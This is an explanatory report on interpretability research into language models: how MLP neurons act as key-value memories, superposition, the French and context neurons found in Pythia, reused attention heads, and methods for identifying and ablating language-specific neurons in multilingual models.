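# Specialised neurons, stored facts and reused attention heads in language models

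## Neurons, attention heads and the two kinds of component

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of such a network compute by reading and altering them while the model runs. They have found some parts that seem tied to one concept or fact, and others that perform the same operation in tasks on unrelated subjects.

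*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) contrasts reused components with specialised ones in a short passage on related work. Its examples of reused components are all attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. The best known is the induction head, which continues a repeated phrase by copying whatever followed it last time. The others are simpler and pick out the previous word or a duplicated one. Earlier studies had found that such heads contribute to arbitrary tasks, often in ways that are hard to predict from what the head does. The specialised components respond to or change one specific thing. Examples are the French-detecting neuron that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), and weights that store a factual association, which links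 a subject, a relation and an object.

By 2023 researchers had worked out circuits for several narrow tasks. A circuit is the set of components, with their connections, that produces a given behaviour. If a model had separate machinery for every task, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. If tasks shared components, what researchers learned from one circuit would help them understand others. Specialised components would be useful for a different reason, since someone might be able to read off or edit a fact stored in a definite place.

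### One prompt through one layer

The models in this report are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a capable model continues with "Seattle". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For simplicity, we can treat each of the eight words here as one token. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and from then on every position carries its own running vector, called the residual stream. This vector ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

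Each layer then does two things in turn. In the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with a rescaling step left out:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Both steps add to the stream, so at any depth the vector at a position is the original token vector plus everything that the attention heads and MLP layers have added so far. Researchers can speak of one head's contribution because it is a term in this sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "of", by an output matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. "Seattle" is the model's top prediction if it has the highest score.

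The attention step comes first. At each position a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better the match, the larger the weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds up what it extracts from those positions in proportion to the weights. For position $t$ its output is

$$\sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The attention pattern $A$ settles where the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what the head takes and how it writes it. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, and a good deal follows from that. A head can have a fixed rule about where to look and pass on whatever it happens to find there.

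Before any attention, the vector at "Needle" in the prompt holds only that word, which could equally mean a sewing needle. A head that attends to the previous token can add information about "Space", so that the position holds both halves of the name. "Needle" is the last subject token, the final token of the subject's name. Because heads cannot attend to later tokens, it is also the first position where the whole name can be present. Heads in later layers can then attend from "of" back to "Needle" and "city".

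The MLP layer processes each position separately, using the same weights for every position. It expands the vector, usually to four times its width, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, then projects the result back down and adds it to the stream. Each entry of the expanded vector is a neuron. A neuron is a much smaller unit than a head. In a model 768 numbers wide, one layer usually has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and 3,072 neurons.

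### The MLP layer as a list of keys and values

A rearrangement of the MLP formula shows why researchers went looking for facts there. Write $k_i$ for the weights that lead into neuron $i$ and $v_i$ for the weights that lead out of it. Then, with the constant terms (biases) omitted,

$$a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the incoming vector matches the neuron's key. The function $\sigma$ (in the simplest case ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) removes weak or negative matches. The result, $a_i$, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the fixed vector $v_i$ the layer adds to the stream. Attention heads also have keys and values, but they compute them from each text, whereas an MLP layer's keys and values are weights that stay the same for every text.

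Suppose an invented neuron has a key that gives 2 points for the presence of "Space" and 2 for "Needle", and a bias of −3. At the "Needle" in the prompt, the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the neuron fires. In "Space Shuttle" or "knitting needle", the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron doesn't fire. If $v_i$ points in the direction that stands for "located in Seattle", the neuron detects a name and writes a consequence of it that was not in the prompt. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes the same idealised mechanism with "Michael Jordan" as the key and "plays basketball" among the values. He calls the first half feature combination and the second half feature recall, and concedes that the two readings are mathematically equivalent for any single matrix.

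The comparison with a memory goes back to the transformer's original designers, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) asked what the memories contain. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each one they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and gave them to graduate students, who had to name any pattern that at least three passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. In lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

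To interpret the values, Geva and her co-authors multiplied each $v_i$ by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, and checked which token scored highest. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of the fifty passages that activate it most do continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". Such a close match between key and value is unusual. Across all neurons in the upper layers, the top token matched the actual continuation of the single most activating passage at most about 3.5% of the time. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons can't be read this directly, and in the lower ten layers the agreement was close to zero.

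Merullo and colleagues cite this study as one of two sources for components that store specific facts. However, the students identified phrases and topics, and the values in the study predicted the next word. Neither amounts to a link between a named subject and a fact about it. Geva and colleagues also found that neurons work in combination. A typical passage activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, hundreds at a time, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. The formula allows one neuron to hold one fact, but it does not guarantee that training produces such neurons.

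The details differ in newer models. Llama 3 uses a gated MLP, in which a neuron's activation depends on the product of two matches rather than on a single match. DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLP layers into many "experts", only a few of which run for each token. In both cases the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so the key-value interpretation still applies.

### Why a neuron may stand for several things

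The students in Geva's study found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some of these were no doubt variants of one theme, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the text that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation alters the model's behaviour with respect to each concept. A neuron that fires on French, and also fires faintly on chemical formulas but without effect, meets only the first definition.

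The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines it as representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction, almost at right angles to the others. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, and the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.

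Their smallest demonstration has five features and two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. These are tiny networks trained on artificial data, so extending the result to language models is an inference. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

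The key-value mechanism still works under superposition, as Beckmann notes. If "Space Needle" is a direction spread over forty neurons, their forty values still add up to a vector that can point towards Seattle, but a search for one neuron that holds the fact will fail.

Researchers study single neurons because an MLP layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual axes matter to the computation. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. Applied to the pair (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave identically even though every coordinate would represent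 something different. It is therefore more sensible to ask what neuron 412 of an MLP layer represents than to ask the same about coordinate 412 of the residual stream.

The question may still have a disappointing answer. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues expected MLP neurons to be readable for this reason, but reported that they were much harder to interpret than attention heads. Much of the field then moved to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to re-express a layer's activations using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Recent results have partly restored the case for studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those learned directions, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of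 subject-verb agreement. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. Finding a small set of neurons that controls a behaviour is good evidence that neurons can be useful units of analysis, but weaker evidence that each one has a single meaning.

### Correlated, needed, or carrying the effect

Claims about components rest on three kinds of experiment, and they support different conclusions.

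The first is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of the text from the model's activations. If the activation of a single neuron is enough to distinguish French passages from English ones, the neuron correlates with French, but it may also correlate with something else. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words. It cannot separate "politician" from "person", because hardly any of the random words refer to people. Even a good probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

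Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measures the effect on the model's performance. For example, a researcher might switch off one attention head and check whether the model can still repeat a phrase from a paragraph earlier. If performance drops, the model needed the component, at least on those texts. If it does not, the model may still use the component, because other components sometimes make up for the loss.

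In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. For example, a component's output on "The Space Needle is in the city of" might be copied into the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If "Seattle" then becomes more likely relative to "Paris", that output carries information relevant to the answer. Most work on circuits relies on this method or refinements of it, as does the causal tracing that researchers have used to look for stored facts. Its main ambiguity, as Merullo and colleagues point out, is that a patched head may affect the answer directly or through a later component that uses its output. They use path patching, a variant that tests one route while holding the others fixed.

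The same component can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a neuron's activation may predict almost perfectly whether text is French, even though removing the neuron makes no measurable difference. When two studies disagree about whether a component is specialised, a useful first check is whether they ran the same kind of test.

### What a component responds to, and how many tasks it serves

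An attention head can be specialised in its operation and still be reused across any subject matter. Merullo and colleagues describe induction heads as implementing specialised functions. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It does this for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested such heads in a small model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places even though the text had no grammar or topic.

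Each component can be classified by what content it responds to and how many tasks it takes part in. The induction head responds to almost any content and takes part in many tasks. The French neuron responds to French, but the number of tasks it takes part in depends on how one counts them. If translation, summarisation and question answering are three tasks, a neuron that fires on all French text may take part in all three whenever the text is French. It would count as specialised if tasks are sorted by language, but might count as reused if they are sorted by what the user wants done.

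The first question is complicated for attention heads because a head may perform one operation that serves many purposes, as *reused* suggests, or do several unrelated things, as a polysemantic neuron does. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines small transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. The models represented the factors in the residual stream along directions at right angles to each other, but the attention heads did not have to divide along the same lines, because only their combined output needed to be correct. Counting the circuits that include a head therefore does not show whether it does the same job in each or a share of several different jobs.

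## A neuron that fires on French text

Gurnee and colleagues found the French neuron in a systematic search of seven models from Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. They looked in each model for neurons that respond to particular features of the text, and tested over 100 features in ten collections. Some features concern a single token, such as whether it is a verb, and others a whole passage, such as its language. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. By the researchers' own estimate, even the largest was more than ten times smaller than the frontier models of 2023, so the effects reported below may have quite different sizes in current systems.

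### Searching with a sparse probe

An ordinary probe gives a weight to every neuron in a layer. If it succeeds, the layer contains information about French, but the researcher still doesn't know which neurons carry it. A k-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons. It computes

$$s = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j, \qquad |S| \le k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and it classifies the text as French if $s$ is positive. When $k = 1$, all that remains is one neuron and a threshold, so a good score means that this neuron separates French from other text without help. The restriction also makes it harder for the probe to learn the task by itself, which is a standing worry with probes that have thousands of weights.

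Raising $k$ shows how many neurons a feature involves. For example, the researchers had hoped to find a neuron that detects false statements. Probes with few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They thought the probe had picked up some general sign of an unexpected continuation, and that the model had no neuron for falsehood.

The hard part is choosing the set $S$. A layer of the 6.9B model has 16,384 neurons, which already makes 134 million possible pairs. The simplest shortcut that Gurnee and colleagues tried ranks neurons by how much more they activate on positive examples $P$ than on negative examples $N$:

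$$d_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

Another method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, discards those with the smallest weights and repeats. The most elaborate uses an optimisation algorithm that, given enough time, can prove that no better set exists. After each selection, the researchers trained a new probe on the chosen neurons and tested it on unseen text.

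For single neurons, the choice of method hardly affected the score. Ranking by the difference in means gave an average F1 score (explained below) of 0.832 and took 0.3 seconds, while the optimisation algorithm gave 0.831 and took 53 seconds. The algorithm searched only a shortlist of fifty neurons picked by the difference in means, which partly explains the agreement. Random selection gave 0.573, so a middling score is weak evidence that a neuron responds specifically to the feature being tested. Researchers now also use sparse probing to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for instance, applies it to 35 yes-or-no tasks, including a group on language identification.

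### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set has 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are French. A neuron fires on 950 of the French sentences and on 190 of the other 9,000. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of French sentences that it catches. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{950}{950 + 190} = 0.83, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{950}{1000} = 0.95$$

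$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.83 \times 0.95}{0.83 + 0.95} = 0.89$$

Plain accuracy would be 97.6%, but this overstates how well the neuron detects French, because a classifier that never answered "French" would still get 90%. F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how much French the test set contains. If there were 99,000 non-French sentences and the neuron fired on them at the same rate, it would produce 2,090 false alarms, and precision would drop to 0.31 and F1 to 0.47.

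The two components of the score help show what a neuron responds to. A neuron with high recall but low precision may respond to something broader than French, such as all Romance languages, or to several unrelated things. One with high precision but low recall may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns in the 6.9B model when they probed for grammatical features. One neuron fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. Another fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but missed the passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and there is no particular reason to expect neurons to follow those categories.

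### French, Go and patents

The researchers searched for language neurons using about 28,000 passages from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. They took each passage from a random place in its document so that the opening would not reveal the speaker's country. They then averaged every neuron's activation over each passage and trained one-neuron probes on the averages. Because they could not tell from an average whether a neuron fired on French in general or only on French nouns, they also recorded the activations token by token. The French neuron fired on French tokens in general and on little else.

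Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons for programming languages and for the source of a document. One neuron in layer 6 of the 1B model fires on the word "return" in Go code, but not in the many other programming languages that use it. Another fires on documents from the US Patent Office. They call these context neurons, and suggest that one of their functions is to resolve ambiguous tokens. "Die", for example, is a verb in English and an article in German, so predicting the next word depends on which language the text is in.

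A neuron at "return" can only respond to the language if attention heads have already brought in information from the surrounding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how this can happen in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six heads there spread their attention widely over the preceding text, and the words themselves affect the attention weights only weakly. Their combined contribution to a neuron's input is then roughly a weighted sum over the earlier tokens:

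$$\sum_{i} p_i \, c(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ depends on the position of the token and $c(x_i)$ is a fixed amount for each word in the vocabulary. For one neuron, "colour", "whilst" and "London" push the sum in one direction, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up many small pieces of evidence. Gibson's formula is an approximation for one layer of one small model. It shows that a simple mechanism can be enough for a context neuron, though the French neuron in Pythia may work differently.

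### The drop from 8% to 0.2%

Gurnee and colleagues then fixed context neurons at zero for every token and measured the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Zeroing one neuron in the 70M model raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss in other contexts. In the 6.9B model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

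Suppose the loss on French had been 2.5 in both models. An 8% rise adds 0.2, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 18%. A 0.2% rise adds 0.005 and cuts it by half a percent. An 18% cut is a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288.

The figures show that the small model relies on its French neuron and that the large model can do nearly as well without the one the researchers removed. They do not show that French matters less to the large model, or that the large model has no neurons dedicated to French. The 6.9B model has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as the 70M model, and the effect of the removal is 40 times smaller, so each neuron has about the same influence relative to the size of its network. Two measurements are too few to establish a rule, but they make the smaller effect look less like a sign that specialisation disappears with scale.

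Redundancy may explain part of this. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing all six changes the probability of the model's preferred next word, initially 0.57, by 0.42 on average. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". If the larger Pythia model processes French in a similar way, ablating one neuron would have a tiny effect even if a small group of neurons did most of the French processing. A one-neuron probe is also badly suited to finding such a group, because it is designed to find the smallest sufficient set and can miss neurons that duplicate each other. Studies of current multilingual models, such as *Isolating Culture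 Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), ablate whole sets of language neurons at once.

A second possibility is that features split as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of it, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Probing the larger model for "all capitals" would then turn up no single neuron that detects all such text well, even though its neurons had become more specialised. The French feature could split in the same way, for instance by type of document, but we can't tell from the ablation figures whether it did.

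Splitting was only one of several patterns across the full set of features. Features for programming languages and facts about people became easier to find in single neurons as models grew, perhaps because larger models have room for rarer features. Features for parts of speech and compound words changed little. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature.

### "Social security" and the danger of a small sample

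Gurnee and colleagues used the same method and found a second group of neurons that looked as selective as the French one. They chose 21 compound words whose meaning differs from that of their parts, including "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they collected 2,000 snippets that ended in it, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in its second word preceded by a different word. In the early layers, many single neurons separated the compound from these other word pairs almost perfectly.

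The same neurons were no longer selective when tested on a much wider range of text. A neuron in layer 1 of the 70M model responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. The original snippets had contained only one of these triggers, so testing on them could not detect the neuron's responses to the others.

The model can still recognise "social security" by combining several such neurons, which is an example of superposition. Suppose three neurons each reach an activation of 2 on "social security", and each reaches 4 on its own unrelated phrase. No threshold on a single neuron can isolate "social security", because the unrelated phrase scores higher. But the sum of the three is 6 for "social security" and only 4 for each unrelated phrase, so a threshold of 5 on the sum works. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer of the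 1B model whose sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

Gurnee and colleagues propose an explanation for why French gets its own neuron while "social security" shares neurons with other phrases. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so phrase features never occur together, and a model can pack many of them into a few neurons with little interference. French, however, can occur with almost any topic. It is also a matter of degree, because a model has to infer it from many small clues, and a weak but real signal is hard to distinguish from interference. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis about why training produced them. In a later comment on the paper, one of its supervisors called this contrast helpful and said the results had largely stood the test of time, while admitting to being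 extremely biased.

### Why nobody can prove that it detects only French

Given the compound words, the French neuron might also have triggers that the researchers never sampled. They tested it on more text than the parliamentary passages, but they accept that they cannot rule out other triggers.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. The neuron also fires on French names in text that is otherwise not French. These could be false alarms, or the neuron could be detecting tokens associated with France, in which case "French text" is the wrong label. Similarly, many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, which are part of the program file but consist of ordinary prose. The test passages also all came from parliamentary debates, so a neuron for French political speech would have passed the first test as easily as a neuron for French.

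A sample can easily miss a neuron's rare triggers. If a trigger occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of one million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even in a much larger sample, a few firings would barely change the averages. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but they found that titles accounted for less than half of its activations on ordinary text. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the probe's score.

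Looking only at the strongest activations can also be misleading. For the layer 1 neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the top 20 examples in a search of ten billion tokens were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German vocabulary.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of counting a neuron as polysemantic when it has one consistent trigger. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron that fires on both river banks and financial banks may just be responding to the word "bank". In nine models, including three from the Pythia suite, sentences that used the same word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that shared a meaning but used different words. Correcting for this in GPT-2 reclassified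 only about a tenth of the neurons that a standard score had marked as polysemantic.

### What later layers do with the German neuron

The 8% rise in loss shows that the 70M model uses its French neuron, but not what it uses the signal for. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) investigated this question in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* for a German neuron in the same model (neuron 669 in layer 3). Its activation on single tokens distinguishes German from English with an F1 of 0.97. The comparison was only with English, so a neuron that also fires on Dutch could have scored just as high.

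The researchers ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average value on English text, which raised the loss on German by over 10%. They then split this effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but gave every later component its activations from the normal run, so only the neuron's addition to the residual stream could change the output. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron unchanged and gave the later components the activations they would have had with it ablated.

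The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. It directly raises the scores of common German tokens and leaves those of common English tokens almost unchanged. Its indirect effect comes through neurons in later layers. Some of these recognise the beginning of a frequent German sequence and promote the token that completes it, but only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams. They tested 189 three-token sequences, placing each after twenty random common German tokens, and found that ablating the German neuron more than doubled the typical loss on them. They had selected the sequences because they depend on the neuron, so the figure does not apply to German phrases in general.

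The German neuron is specialised in the sense that it responds to one kind of content, but many different predictions depend on it, and Quirke and colleagues think it may contribute to other circuits that they did not find. The components that complete the phrases are harder to identify because the n-grams, unlike the German signal, do not correspond to individual neurons.

EleutherAI published copies of the model saved throughout training, so the researchers could also track how the neuron developed. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most of them soon lost the ability, and ablating most of them made no noticeable difference to the loss. Neuron 669 had an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved copy, but removing it raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at the 20th copy, compared with over 10% by the 100th. The neuron already detected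 German well, and the effect of removing it grew because the rest of the network came to use it more. An ablation result therefore depends on the components that read a neuron as well as on the neuron itself, which is another reason to be careful with the comparison between the 70M and 6.9B models.

It is still unclear why the dependence developed. The model could already predict the German sequences before its predictions relied on neuron 669, and it predicted them hardly any better afterwards. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the dependence reduces interference by preventing neurons that complete German phrases from firing by accident on text in other languages.

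## Sets of language neurons in multilingual models

Since neurons can substitute for each other, finding all the neurons that respond to a language and removing them together is a stronger test than removing one French neuron. Tang, Luo and colleagues proposed what became the usual way of finding them in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). They worked with existing models such as LLaMA-2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and 2.29 million neurons. They compared seven languages and kept the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two of them.

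### Ranking neurons by entropy

Their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts by running the model on a large sample of text in each language. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For each neuron they recorded the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation was above zero, written $p_k$. They then divided these fractions by their sum, so that they add up to one, and computed the entropy of the result:

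$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Entropy is low when a neuron fires mostly in one language and highest when it fires equally often in all of them.

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of French tokens, 2% of Spanish tokens and 1% each of Chinese and Vietnamese tokens. These fractions add up to 0.44, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.909, 0.045, 0.023 and 0.023. The entropy is 0.087 + 0.141 + 0.086 + 0.086 = 0.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that is equally active in all four languages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

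The division removes information about how often the neuron fires overall. A neuron that fired a hundred times less often in every language would also score 0.40. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold that the activation probability must exceed in at least one language, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B the threshold was 0.515, so the neuron in the example would fail despite its low entropy. The selected neurons fire on more than half of the tokens in some language, which favours neurons that respond to a language in general over neurons for specific features such as French verb endings. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and warns that the result depends heavily on these thresholds.

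It also depends on which languages the researcher includes. A neuron that fires on 40% of tokens in French and in Spanish, and on 1% in Chinese and in Vietnamese, has an entropy of 0.81. If the researcher leaves out Spanish, its entropy falls to 0.22, the same as the more selective neuron in the first example would have on the remaining three languages.

### Switching a language off or on

In LLaMA-2 70B the method selected about 23,000 neurons. Each language had between roughly 5,000 and 6,200, except English, which had 836. To test them, Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero, asked the model open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. Some of the averages were:

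| Neurons switched off | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 |

Removing random neurons made little difference, so the choice of neurons matters. But removing the Spanish neurons damaged French answers almost as much as removing the French neurons did. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered a question about climbing Everest in a mix of English and traditional Chinese characters, although the question used simplified ones.

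Raising the activations had the opposite effect. LLaMA-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. When the researchers set a language's neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 73% to 90% for French and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. The quality scores changed much less, and the Vietnamese score fell slightly.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, repeated the search with 21 languages in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Nemo. They also changed the intervention, adding the average activations of the target language's neurons to their existing values instead of overwriting them, and setting the activations of the unwanted language's neurons to zero. They then asked Llama-3.1 six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", and tried to make it answer in a different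 language from the question. They succeeded 42% of the time using the top 1% of neurons and 55% of the time using the top 5%. Overwriting the same 5% worked only 43% of the time. The method worked better for languages such as German and Japanese than for languages that probably had little training data.

When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the English neurons and asked questions in English, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also switched off the French neurons, Russian became the most common replacement. Some answers still came out in English, so other parts of the model must also contribute to English output.

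The two studies found language neurons in different layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 in the second layer, only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They suggested that the early neurons convert text from each language into a shared representation and the late ones convert it back. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the language neurons are in layers 17 to 28, with few in the early layers. If newer models also convert text into a shared representation near the start, they must do it in a way that LAPE does not detect.

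### Neurons that are active but not needed

LAPE selects neurons by their activity alone, which does not show that the model needs them. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tried to select neurons by their contribution to the output instead. Their method works backwards from the model's output score, dividing it at each layer among the components that produced it, which gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. They then select neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis in one language, meaning that a few texts give extreme values, and low kurtosis in the others. They use intervention only to check the selection, by setting the chosen neurons to zero and measuring the damage.

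In one test, LLaMA-2 7B answered multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Its accuracy in Vietnamese was 37.2%. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by LAPE, which were the most selectively active, did not reduce accuracy (38.3%), while zeroing the same number chosen by CRANE reduced it to 22.3%.

Le and Li describe their neurons as language-selective but non-exclusive. Their figures fit "non-exclusive" better than "language-selective". Zeroing the Vietnamese set also reduced accuracy in English from 45.8% to 35.2%. Zeroing the English set lowered accuracy by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese. One part of their scoring formula divides the loss in the target language by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in another language, so equal damage would give 0.5. Their results give 0.55 for the English set and 0.58 for the Vietnamese set. Zeroing the Chinese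 set did less damage to Chinese than zeroing random neurons did. In the chat version of the model, zeroing the English set harmed Vietnamese answers more than zeroing the Vietnamese set did.

Random guessing would give about 25% on these tests, so the Vietnamese result means the model had stopped performing the task. Neurons the model needs to answer multiple-choice questions in any language could produce much of this pattern. CRANE finds neurons that matter more than the ones LAPE finds, but it is less clear that they matter because of the language.

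### Activity below zero

LAPE also ignores negative activations. Many newer models use the SiLU activation function, which can output small negative values. Suppose a neuron averages −0.20 on English text and −0.05 on text in other languages, with little variation around each average. Its activation would distinguish English almost perfectly, but LAPE would treat the neuron as inactive in every language.

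*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of activations instead. For each neuron, the researchers estimate how its activations are distributed in each language, and then measure how far the distributions for languages $k$ and $m$ overlap:

$$S_{k,m} = \int \min\big(f_k(v),\, f_m(v)\big)\, dv$$

Here $f_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. If this overlap is below a threshold, the neuron counts as a language neuron, and the smaller group contains its language or languages.

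In Llama-3.1-8B, this method identified 2,972 neurons for single languages, compared with 4,587 from LAPE. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages. Across the seven languages tested, the loss rose by an average of about 1.2 in the target language and 0.006 in the others. A rise of 1.2 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 70%. On Wikipedia text, replacing these activations did on average 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as replacing those of LAPE's neurons.

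Part of this advantage might have come from the selection, since replacing a neuron's activation changes it more when the neuron's distributions are well separated. The researchers checked this by shifting the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by only 0.013, equally in all languages, so the size of the change cannot explain the result.

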